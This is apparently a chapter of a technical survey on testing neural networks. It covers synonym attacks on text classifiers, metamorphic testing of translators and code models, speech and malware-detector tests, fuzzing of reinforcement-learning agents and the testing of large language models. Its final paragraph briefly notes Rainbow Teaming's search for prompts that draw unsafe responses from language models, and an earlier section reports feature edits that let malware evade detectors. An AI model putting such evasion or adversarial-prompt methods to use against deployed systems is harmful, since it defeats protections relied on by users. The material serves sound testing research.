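In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people more directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the reviews altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.70. For 32% of these reviews, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

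Morris and colleagues then tightened the filters until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and rejected any change that added a grammar error. The table shows how the genetic search performed under these filters and under the looser ones of TextFooler, a later attack that replaces the most influential words first. The target was BERT, a much stronger language network, trained to classify film reviews.

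| Search method | Success, loose filters | Success, strict filters | Queries, loose filters | Queries, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 10.6% | 77 | 27 |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 12.0% | 3,226 | 4,432 |

The choice of filter changed the success rate by about 80 points, and the choice of search by four at most. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than the greedy one under both sets of filters, but needed 42 times as many queries with loose filters and 164 times as many with strict ones. Morris and colleagues found that removing the grammar check from the strict greedy attack raised its success rate by only one point, to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

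The strict standard probably rejects some fair tests. A sentiment classifier only has to recognise whether a review is favourable, and a review's meaning can change while it stays just as hostile. This also explains how 92.3% of answers could match the original label while people doubted that the meaning had survived. But other substitutions make the original label less accurate. TextFooler turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that calls the new version negative is arguably right.

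Later work found similar problems with other sources of synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that a large share of the substitutes generated by four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the sentence's meaning. Methods that look up synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, ignore which sense of a word is meant, so a film's "plot" could become a "patch", which is a synonym only for a plot of land.

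People can also search for adversarial examples by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers replaced words in a text while watching the classifier's response. Their examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms and no better at preserving sentiment, but took far less computation to find.

Retraining did not help in either study of the genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data. The retrained network classified nearly all of those correctly but was no harder to attack on test reviews. Morris and colleagues also found no significant change in robustness after retraining on examples from TextFooler or from their stricter version of it. Both studies, like RobOT's evaluation, attacked the retrained networks starting from new inputs.

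### Checking translations without a correct translation

A translation has no single right answer, so a tester can't simply compare labels. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, used a metamorphic relation instead: if two sentences differ by one word of the same kind, their translations should have similar grammatical structures. The tool works in four steps:

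1. Replace one noun or adjective in a sentence with another word of the same part of speech, chosen by BERT to fit the context.
2. Translate the original and all its variants.
3. Parse each translation into its phrases and their grammatical relations.
4. Report the variants whose structure differs most from the original's, if the difference exceeds a threshold.

For example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus with cute people" into Chinese, but it translated the version with "tall people" as "I live on campus, I am tall". The structure had changed, so the tool reported the translation. Comparing structures works better than comparing characters because a translator may correctly move a phrase such as "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end.

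He and colleagues used 200 English sentences to find 64 faulty cases in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator. About 70% of the top-ranked reports were real errors, so a person still had to check each one. These results are for the 2019 versions of the services, and He and colleagues noticed that some of the errors disappeared after they released their data.

The relation can't detect an error that stays the same across all the variants. In an example from He and colleagues, a visitor to Zurich Zoo relied on a translation saying that children up to 15 get in free, when the German text said they get in free on their birthday. If the translator had dropped the birthday condition from every variant, all the translations would have had the same structure and the tool would have reported nothing.

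*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) checks a different relation, that a phrase should have a similar translation wherever it appears. It found 123 wrong translations from Google and 142 from Bing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks from a review of 1,024 papers. The researchers used 36 of them to test large language models and checked 937 apparent violations by hand, of which about 62% were real errors. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which covers the same experiments, the false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so the hand-made relation is often the weakest part of the test.

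### Changing a program without changing what it does

Some networks describe source code. *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on Java methods, which are short named blocks of code. NeuralCodeSum writes an English summary of a method, while code2seq and code2vec predict its name. If a tool rewrites a method without changing what it does, the original summary or name should still fit, and this expectation serves as the oracle.

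CoCoFuzzing has ten mutation operators. One declares a variable that nothing uses, one renames a variable, and one duplicates an assignment. Two disguise numbers, for instance by writing `x = 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1` instead of `x = 1.0`. The other five insert branches or loops that never run, as in this example:

```
int total = price * count;
if (false) { int unused = 0; }
return total;
```

Rules for changing code without changing its behaviour are easy to get slightly wrong. CoCoFuzzing duplicates an assignment only if it calls no other method, but this doesn't rule out `x = x + 1`, which adds 2 when it runs twice. Adding and then subtracting the same decimal can also leave a tiny rounding error. Java's compiler rejects a `while` loop whose condition is the constant `false`, although it accepts the same condition in an `if` statement.

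For each method, the tool tries every operator, keeps the version that activates the most new neurons, and repeats the process on that version. It stops after three changes, or earlier if no version activates a new neuron. Wei and colleagues chose this limit by measuring how much of the resulting code was padding. Padding made up 9% of the code after one change and 60% after ten. An earlier study had found that about 28% of the code in real projects was unused.

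They measured the damage by the drop in average scores over 1,000 methods. For summaries they used BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. For names they used F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of correct words that the network found. If the real name is `getMaxValue` and the network predicts `getMax`, the first share is 100%, the second is 67%, and F1 is 80%. The table also includes the most damaging single operator for each network, applied once.

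| Network and measure | Original methods | Random changes, up to three | Guided changes, up to three | Most damaging operator, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum, BLEU | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 |
| code2seq, F1 | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 |
| code2vec, F1 | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 |

Search guided by neuron coverage beat random choice on all three networks, but part of its advantage probably comes from choosing more damaging operators. It favoured dead branches and loops, which also did the most damage on their own. Inserting one unreachable `if` statement into every method harmed NeuralCodeSum as much as the whole guided search did. A fairer baseline would pick at random from only the dead branches and loops. The guided search also ran the network on up to ten versions for every one it kept, while the random baseline needed no such runs.

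Renaming a variable hardly affected any of the networks, but duplicating one assignment cut NeuralCodeSum's BLEU score from 40.82 to 9.29. Wei and colleagues attribute NeuralCodeSum's weakness to the fact that it processes a method as one long sequence of symbols, whereas the other two networks also use the program's grammatical structure.

The small drops that Wei and colleagues report for single operators on code2vec are hard to interpret. In a separate check of whether the position of a change matters, they applied six of the operators to the same methods ten times. The average F1 for code2vec was between 54.6 and 60.5, higher than the 47.68 reported for the unmodified methods, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same set-up.

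Wei and colleagues also retrained the networks, starting from 10,000 training methods, and tested them on unmodified code. Adding guided mutants raised NeuralCodeSum's BLEU from 16.50 to 22.30, while adding random mutants raised it to 20.32. For code2vec, F1 rose from 11.54 to 15.48 with guided mutants and to 15.13 with random ones. Random mutants alone produced most of the gain for these two networks, and all the networks had so little training data that almost any extra examples might have helped.

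Researchers remain interested in such tests for newer models. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* lists code reliability among the issues they now examine with metamorphic relations.

### Speech with a known transcript

Recordings are as easy to alter slightly as images, but speech recognisers are harder to cover. Those of that period were often recurrent, so their behaviour depended on the order of the sounds as well as the sounds themselves. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reduced the network's hidden state to a few numbers and divided their range into a grid. The state moves between cells of the grid as the network processes a recording. One set of coverage criteria counts the cells that the tests visit, and another counts the moves between cells. Only the second can distinguish two recordings that visit the same cells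 in a different order.

*RNN-Test* (2019), from the DLFuzz team, takes a more direct approach by following the gradient to find small changes that disturb the hidden state. It can also add a coverage term, as DLFuzz does. The paper reports tests on a text generator and a spelling corrector as well as a speech recogniser.

Both tools judge the result against the original recording's transcript, usually by the word error rate:

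word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the correct transcript

If a speech recogniser transcribes "the ship sails at noon" as "the sheep sails at noon", one of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. The tester has to decide how high a rate counts as a failure, which isn't necessary with a classifier's label.

*CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) starts from text instead of recordings. It has a speech synthesiser read a sentence aloud and gives the audio to several recognisers. The correct transcript is known in advance, so no one has to label the audio. Because the synthesiser may mispronounce the sentence, CrossASR counts an error only if at least one other recogniser transcribed the audio correctly, and discards the audio if they all failed. This is differential testing again, but here the correct answer is known.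 The discarded cases may include some of the most serious weaknesses.

Many later speech recognisers use transformers, which do not carry one running state through a recording. DeepStellar's grid would need redesigning for them, but CrossASR's method would not, because it uses only the transcripts.

### Malware described as a list of features

In 2017, Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test six malware-detection networks, three for Android apps and three for PDF documents. Each network takes as input a list of features that another program extracts from the file, rather than the file itself, and DeepXplore's search changes that list.

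For Android, the list has 545,333 entries, each 1 if the app has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. DeepXplore could change only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it wants. It could add features but not remove them, since an app that loses a permission may stop working. Because each entry can only be 0 or 1, DeepXplore used the gradient to choose which features to add, not to set the size of a change. In one case, it added several features, including permission to make phone calls, and a detector then marked a malicious app as harmless.

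This constraint keeps the label correct more reliably than a limit on pixel changes does. The app's code stays the same, so a malicious app is still malicious however many permissions it requests.

A list of 135 features describes each PDF, including the file's size and the number of fonts. DeepXplore followed rules from earlier work on how each feature may change. One malicious document escaped detection after several counts rose sharply, including the number of actions, from 0 to 21.

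From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found all 2,000 possible disagreements for each Android detector and 789 to 1,253 for the PDF detectors. The Android result may be partly due to weak networks. Harmless apps make up 95.7% of the collection, so labelling every app harmless would be more accurate than the weakest detector, which scored 92.66%. Neuron coverage can't have contributed much to the PDF results, because the ordinary test documents already activated every neuron.

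### Where each transfer was hardest

| Input | Kind of change | What was meant to keep it valid | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings for a text generator | One-character edits | Permitted characters | Forbidden words and repetition |
| Reviews and sentence pairs | Synonyms | Word vectors, a language model and a cap on replacements | Original label |
| Sentences to translate | One noun or adjective | Same part of speech, chosen to fit the context | Similar sentence structure |
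| Java methods | Ten kinds of rewriting | Rules for preserving behaviour, and a limit of three changes | Original summary or name |
| Speech | Altered or synthesised audio | Small changes, or a correct transcript from another recogniser | Known transcript |
| Apps and PDFs | Edited features | Rules about which features may change | Disagreement between networks |

For text classifiers, the genetic search carried over from images almost intact, and the hardest part to replace was the limit on changes to the input. *TextAttack* (2020) presents a library that splits each attack into a search method, a goal, a transformation and a set of constraints. In its version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, only the transformation and the constraints deal with words. For translation, the difficulty was the oracle, since a good translation can have an unexpected structure and a bad one can look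 normal.

For source code, most of the effort went into designing the mutation operators. Researchers have to argue that each operator preserves the program's behaviour, but if it does, they can reuse the original label with more confidence than for most images. The mutated code may still be unrealistic, for example because it contains many branches that never run.

Realistic speech recordings with known transcripts are hard to get. A synthesiser can produce any number of spoken sentences, but it can't reproduce the full range of accents, hesitations and background noise that a speech recogniser must handle.

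For malware, Pei and colleagues edited lists of file features but did not report rebuilding the files and opening or running them. Some edited lists may not match any possible document, because features can depend on one another. Adding fonts to a PDF, for example, also changes its size. The results show that the networks are easy to mislead, but an attacker would still have to build a working file with the edited features.

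## How are driving systems and reinforcement-learning agents tested by the same methods?

A test of an image classifier ends when it labels a single picture, but a driving system makes several decisions a second, and each one changes what its camera records next. Networks that fly aircraft, play games or control robots also affect their own later inputs. Many of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions in an environment and training favours the actions that earn the most reward, a score that the designers define. Researchers call the trained network an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy.

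To test an agent, the tester usually sets up a starting state, such as the positions of all the cars on a stretch of road, and runs the agent from there in a simulator. This produces an episode, a sequence of states and actions. A failure is an event such as a collision, which the simulator can detect without a human label, so the oracle is often easier to supply than for images. But every test requires a whole simulation.

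### Altered camera frames

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), one of the first tools for testing driving networks, still checked the steering angle frame by frame. It tested three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by the education company Udacity. The networks expressed steering angles of up to 25 degrees in either direction on a scale from −1 to 1. DeepTest had nine image transformations: brightness, contrast, blur, translation, scaling, shearing, rotation, and artificial rain and fog made with Photoshop filters.

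A greedy search combined the transformations:

1. Take an image from the stack, which at first holds only the seeds.
2. Apply two transformations with random settings.
3. If the result raises neuron coverage, save it as a test, add it to the stack, and give both transformations priority in later attempts on the same image.
4. After a set number of failed attempts, move on to the next image.

The oracle compared the network's angle for the altered image with the human label for the original. The network passed if

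(labelled angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. For the network called Chauffeur, the paper gives an MSE of 0.06. With λ set to 5, the squared error could reach 0.30, which is an error of 0.55 on the scale, or almost 14 degrees. That is a generous allowance when the maximum angle is 25 degrees. The choice of λ largely determined how many errors the tool reported:

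| λ | Single transformations | Rain | Fog | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

At λ = 5 the total was 6,339 errors, of which 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by eye and judged only 130 to be false alarms. The counts for single transformations leave out any setting that changed a network's average error by more than 0.03, because a heavily rotated road may call for a different steering angle. But this rule also excludes any harmless-looking change that does confuse the network on most images.

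The greedy search raised coverage as intended. In Chauffeur's image-processing network, 100 seeds activated 46% of the neurons, the seven simpler transformations applied separately brought this to 75%, and the greedy search reached 88%. However, the paper doesn't compare the number of errors found with and without coverage guidance on an equal budget, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the guidance helped find faults.

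### Do wrong steering angles cause crashes?

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) measured how often steering errors led to crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an agent that had won one track of a CARLA competition. They ran the agent 1,000 times, for ten seconds (100 frames) each time, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. The car never crashed with one wrong frame per run, but it crashed in 2.3% of runs with ten wrong frames and 11.5% with 50.

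A wrong steering angle on a single frame is weak evidence of danger, because the agent usually corrects it over the next few frames. Scattered errors to the left and right also partly cancel out. But fog affects every frame and may push the steering the same way each time, so Rambo's errors in fog could still be serious. Running whole episodes in fog would show whether they are.

### Fuzzing the starting state

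MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, because altering a later frame would break the continuity of the episode. After two hours of random sampling to fill a pool of starting states, it repeats these steps:

1. Choose a start from the pool, favouring those where a slight change alters the total reward most.
2. Add a small random change and check that the new start is permitted.
3. Run the agent.
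4. If it crashes, save the start as a failure.
5. Otherwise, add the start to the pool if its total reward is lower than its parent's or if the sequence of states is unfamiliar.

Reward can guide the search because designers usually penalise dangerous behaviour. A driving agent, for example, loses reward for hitting something or running a red light, so a falling reward suggests that the search is getting closer to a crash.

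The test for unfamiliar sequences takes the place of coverage. MDPFuzz estimates how likely a sequence is, given the earlier ones:

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each fraction is the chance of moving from one state to the next. Suppose a car can only be in its lane or on the verge. In earlier episodes it started in the lane 95% of the time, moved from the lane to the verge 5% of the time, and stayed on the verge 20% of the time. The sequence "lane, verge, verge" scores 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0095, just under the tool's threshold of 0.01, so the tool adds the starting state to the pool. Real states are continuous, so the tool uses probability densities in the same way.

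Pang and colleagues tested five systems for 12 hours each. Two drove in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert. The others were a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which keeps aircraft from colliding; Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without touching; and BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The table gives averages over three runs.

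| System | Mutated starts | Crashes | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, imitation | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.02% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |

Testing each mutated start in CARLA took about 12 seconds, while Zhang and Sui's batched image fuzzer tested more than 400 images per second. Guidance matters more when so few tests can be run. For the first CARLA agent, two hours of random sampling produced one crash, while fuzzing produced an average of 27 every two hours.

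### A replication without the coverage term

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found fewer crashes when reward alone guided it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found the opposite. They also found serious bugs in the published code. In Coop Navi, the pool stored the final state of each episode instead of its start, so later tests could begin from a game that was already over. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five changed nothing. The published code included the reward-only version for just one environment, and that version was slowed by still running all the coverage calculations. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the same calculations slowed the reward-only version in the original comparison.

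With the bugs fixed, the reward-only version found more failures than the version that also used coverage in three of the four environments tested, all except CARLA. The researchers then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests in seven environments. The reward-only version found at least as many failures in every environment, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time in every environment except CARLA. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried clearly justified the coverage term.

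This is strong evidence against MDPFuzz's coverage term. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so speed can't explain the difference. The reward was already a better guide for the search than coverage, as the gradient is in attacks on image classifiers.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six environments, but not in Lunar Lander, where an agent must land a spacecraft. That agent was by far the hardest to test because it failed from only about 0.5% of starts. Those starts were clustered together, which should have favoured a search that mutates promising starts. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing also seemed to find failures that were more spread out, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters.

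### Recombining episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are whole episodes. Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another. The combined episode only makes sense if the two originals pass through similar states, so STARLA searches for a point where they match.

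It compares states by the agent's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. Two states match if, for every action, their estimates fall into the same bucket. With buckets of width 1, a state with estimates of 3.1 for "left" and 4.2 for "right" matches one with 3.4 and 4.9, but not one with 3.1 and 5.2. To mutate an episode, it slightly changes one state and runs the agent from there.

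STARLA minimises three fitness functions:

- the total reward of the episode;
- one minus the probability of a failure, as predicted by a separate model from the kinds of state in the episode;
- the agent's average certainty, measured as the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices of action.

STARLA saves simulation time by scoring recombined episodes without running them. The joined halves may not form a possible episode, however, so STARLA replays the final candidates in the simulator. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the candidate episode, STARLA shows it the state from that episode instead of the simulator's state. If the agent still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode.

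Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this substitution by noting that the two states usually had a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) below 0.25, but that is a loose standard. In Mountain Car, one of their two test environments, a state consists of a car's position and velocity. The states (0.2, 0.02) and (0.4, 0.04) have a cosine distance of zero, although the second car is in a different place and moving twice as fast. Some of the confirmed failures may therefore depend on showing the agent misleading information.

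The other environment was Cart-Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent failed if the cart left its track or, in Mountain Car, if the car crossed the left border. STARLA starts from random episodes, and the table shows results with and without counting those episodes in the budget.

| Environment | Random starting episodes counted? | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
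|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | No | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | No | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA's advantage ranged from 11% to 32%, and statistical tests over 20 runs indicate that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But under random testing, the Cart-Pole agent already failed in a third of its episodes and the Mountain Car agent in 13%, so random testing is enough to show that these agents are unreliable. The results don't show how STARLA would perform on an agent that fails once in 200 episodes, like the one in Lunar Lander.

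### Agents with opponents

In a game, the test can be a situation that an opponent or team-mate helps to create. MADRID applies MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity search behind DeepHyperion's map of digits, to a trained agent in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* that this search uncovered strategic weaknesses in the agent's play.

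Anne and colleagues' method, GAME, evolves both sides of a contest. It fixes a varied set of strategies for one side, searches for strategies that beat them, and then swaps sides. It judges whether two strategies differ by passing video of the contests through CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, so nobody has to choose features by hand. In a wrestling game between soft robots and in a card game, GAME produced stronger but less varied strategies than searching against fixed opponents did.

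The narrower range is a disadvantage for testing a finished agent, which doesn't change between tests anyway. Evolving both sides is more useful for producing strong opponents to test the agent against. Losing to a strong opponent doesn't necessarily mean the agent has a fault, though, because even perfect play may lose from some positions.

### Failures that nobody could avoid

Driving tests can also produce failures that aren't the agent's fault. If a test places a pedestrian one metre in front of a fast-moving car, no driver could stop in time. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a fault only if an ideal agent could have avoided it from the same starting state.

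The researchers argue separately for each environment that every test starts from a solvable state. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the simulator keeps other vehicles from causing crashes, so the agent could always stay where it is. This is convincing if the simulator does reliably prevent those crashes. In BipedalWalker, the episode begins on flat ground, with a flat stretch between obstacles. For ACAS Xu, the researchers cap aircraft speed at 1,100 feet per second and state that they use no unsolvable starts. A speed limit alone can't guarantee this, since two aircraft could still start too close together to turn away.

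A later experiment suggests that most of the ACAS Xu crashes were avoidable. The researchers labelled frames from the crashes with actions that would have prevented the collision, and retrained the networks on them along with ordinary episodes. Another 12 hours of fuzzing then found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before. Those 29 could be either faults or situations in which a collision was unavoidable.

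A more general check is to run several other agents from the same start. If any of them gets through safely, the failure was avoidable. If they all crash, it may still have been avoidable, because a better agent might have succeeded. This check also suits STARLA, whose mutations can change a cart's speed mid-episode, possibly when it is already too close to the end of the track to stop.

### From the simulator to the road

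A crash in a simulator may depend on an inaccuracy in the simulation. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial weather may not match real conditions, which vary with the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops. The environments for ACAS Xu and Coop Navi leave out physical effects altogether. This makes them fast (one second of flight takes about 6 milliseconds to simulate), but it also means a manoeuvre that works there might not work in a real aircraft.

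Randomness makes failures harder to interpret. CARLA chooses at random which way vehicles turn at junctions, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found no way to control this completely, so the same start can lead to a crash in one run and not in the next. In Lunar Lander they fixed the random settings, which made every failure repeatable but also meant that the agent always landed on the same terrain. Where repeated runs are practical, a tester could run each failing start 20 times with different random settings and give priority to the starts that crash most often.

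Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using a cheap simulator to find suspicious episodes and then running only those on real hardware. They estimated the budget for this in experiments run entirely in simulation. Pang and colleagues also worked only in simulators, as did Mazouni and Gotlieb, so both teams' crash counts can be used to compare search methods but don't show how many of the failures would occur in a real vehicle.

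## Can these methods test large language models?

A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes its answer one token at a time. In ordinary use, it can give a wrong answer, change its answer when someone rewords the question, write faulty code or carry out only part of an instruction. Researchers have had to redesign the mutations, the oracle and the feedback to search for these failures.

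### What changes when the output is text

A question to a language model can have several correct answers, just as a sentence can have several correct translations. If asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly answer "son" or "successor".

Language models also usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used the LLMORPH tool to run 561,267 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, then repeated the 99,099 that failed until each had run ten times. Of those, only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer.

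Cho and colleagues conclude that this inconsistency is not a major concern. That is reasonable for an average over half a million tests, but the inconsistency matters more to a search that keeps individual prompts. If every prompt had the same 5% chance of failing, a search that tried 1,000 prompts once each would record about 50 failures, but those 50 prompts would be no more likely to fail again than the rest.

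Each test is also slow. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran about 900 tests in two hours, or one every eight seconds. Each test needs one language model to write the prompt, another to answer it and usually a third to judge the answer.

Many companies offer their models only as an online service, so outsiders can use neuron coverage and other white-box methods only on models with published weights.

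### Rewriting prompts

LLMORPH uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as typing errors, and a language model, Hermes 2, for harder ones, such as paraphrases. The rewritten text is usually grammatical, whereas older synonym attacks often produced ungrammatical text. But Hermes 2 sometimes changes too much or too little, and faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, the tool turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" when the misspelling was supposed to remain understandable to a reader.

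Sorokin and colleagues avoid editing text altogether. They test assistants that drivers can ask for directions or tell to adjust the car. Each candidate in their genetic algorithm, STELLAR, is a list of features, which for navigation include the type of venue, the minimum rating, how polite the driver is and whether the request contains filler words. GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a request such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." Crossover and mutation act only on the list:

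| Candidate | Venue | Cuisine | Minimum rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | restaurant | Italian | 4 |
| Parent 2 | bar | German | 5 |
| Child | restaurant | German | 4 |

Combining two lists still produces a sensible request, whereas joining halves of two sentences would often produce nonsense. A few rules remove odd combinations, such as a hospital with a cuisine.

The weak point is turning the list into a sentence. If GPT-4o-mini leaves out the minimum rating, the assistant may be blamed for ignoring a condition it was never given. Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. At that rate, about 58 of 900 tests would use an invalid request. Not all of these would count as failures, but random testing of one navigation system found only 22 failures per run, so a small share of invalid requests could distort the results.

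### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

As with translations, a metamorphic relation can miss an error that stays the same when the input changes. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens, using datasets that included correct answers to the original questions. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
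|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relations flagged only 10 of the 37 wrong original answers. They also flagged many cases where the original answer was correct. Some of these are useful finds, because the model failed only on the altered version, and others are false alarms.

Many false alarms came from comparing the two answers. LLMORPH treats free-form answers as equivalent if another network scores their similarity at 0.8 or higher. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this check treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different. *From Untestable to Testable* explains that developers may be able to deal with genuine violations by changing the prompt or filtering the output.

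Some tasks allow an exact check. In the car-control tests, Sorokin and colleagues start from a target state, such as the front left window open and the rear seat heating on medium. After the assistant responds, a program compares the car's simulated state with the target and checks that nothing else has changed. Testers can also check code by running a model's function on inputs with known results, however the function is written.

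For everything else, testers increasingly use a judge model, a language model instructed to grade answers. Sorokin and colleagues use one to rate whether a reply addresses the request and how clear or direct it is. They compared several judges with human ratings using F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses.

| Judge model | F1, navigation | F1, car control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.96 |
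| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.63 |

They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it was fast and cheap. Its F1 of 0.71 on navigation would mean that nearly three in ten of its reports were wrong, if false alarms and missed failures were equally common. Ten BMW participants didn't fully agree with each other either. Their agreement was 0.62 on whether a reply was relevant and 0.43 on whether it was direct, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison used only a few dozen question-and-answer pairs for each task, so small differences between the judges mean little.

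A search can make a judge's errors more common, because it selects prompts that lead to low scores for any reason. If the judge unfairly marks down replies to slang, the population will fill up with prompts that use slang. Evolutionary searches for computer programs have the same problem. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that rerunning the candidate programs eliminated a fivefold headline result and the ranking of strategies on that task. Sorokin and colleagues tested their navigation judge on answers generated for that test, so its error rate could be higher on the failures selected by the search.

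### Neuron coverage in transformers

Ren, Song and colleagues tested coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Antidote or Placebo* (2026). Their main results cover BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all small or old by current standards. They defined neurons as the outputs of the attention modules, which combine information from different tokens, and of the ordinary layers between them.

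A transformer calculates these outputs for every token, so Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text. Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it can hide a strong response to a single token. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 for one token and 0 for the other 19 averages only 0.25.

As with image classifiers, neuron coverage at low thresholds reached its maximum too easily to be useful. With a threshold of 0.25, 5,000 ordinary texts activated all of BERT's neurons.

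The researchers then added two kinds of altered text to the ordinary texts. One kind changed the model's prediction, and the other had similar alterations that didn't change it. For decoder-only models, such as Llama 2, the texts that caused errors raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points, and the harmless ones raised it by 21.6. Averaged over all the criteria and model types, the difference was about 0.3 points. Almost all of the increase therefore came from adding new text, whether or not it made the model fail.

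Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the ordinary texts with sets of slight variations on a few of them. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. A tester could use coverage to choose a varied set of prompts, though simpler measures of variety might do as well.

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. It started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. A mutant counted as a failure if it changed the classification.

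| Guidance | Failures per 10,000 mutants | Reported time for coverage guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

With all three criteria, the fuzzer found 29% more failures from the same number of mutants. But random mutation, at its original failure rate, would have needed only about 2,870 more mutants to find as many, or 11 per second over those 265 seconds. A graphics card can run a small classifier like BERT much faster than that, so the advantage might disappear if both methods had the same amount of time.

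The random version also seems to have mutated only the original texts, while the guided version could mutate its own mutants. As in the earlier image experiments, some of the gain may therefore come from keeping a queue of mutants. The fuzzer also resembles the image tools in that it makes small changes and relies on the original label still being correct.

### Topics and styles in place of neurons

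Quality-diversity search doesn't need access to a model's neurons, because the tester can define variety by the content of the prompts. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MAP-Elites to language models in this way. They focused on unsafe responses but also tested question answering, where they report finding hundreds of effective adversarial prompts.

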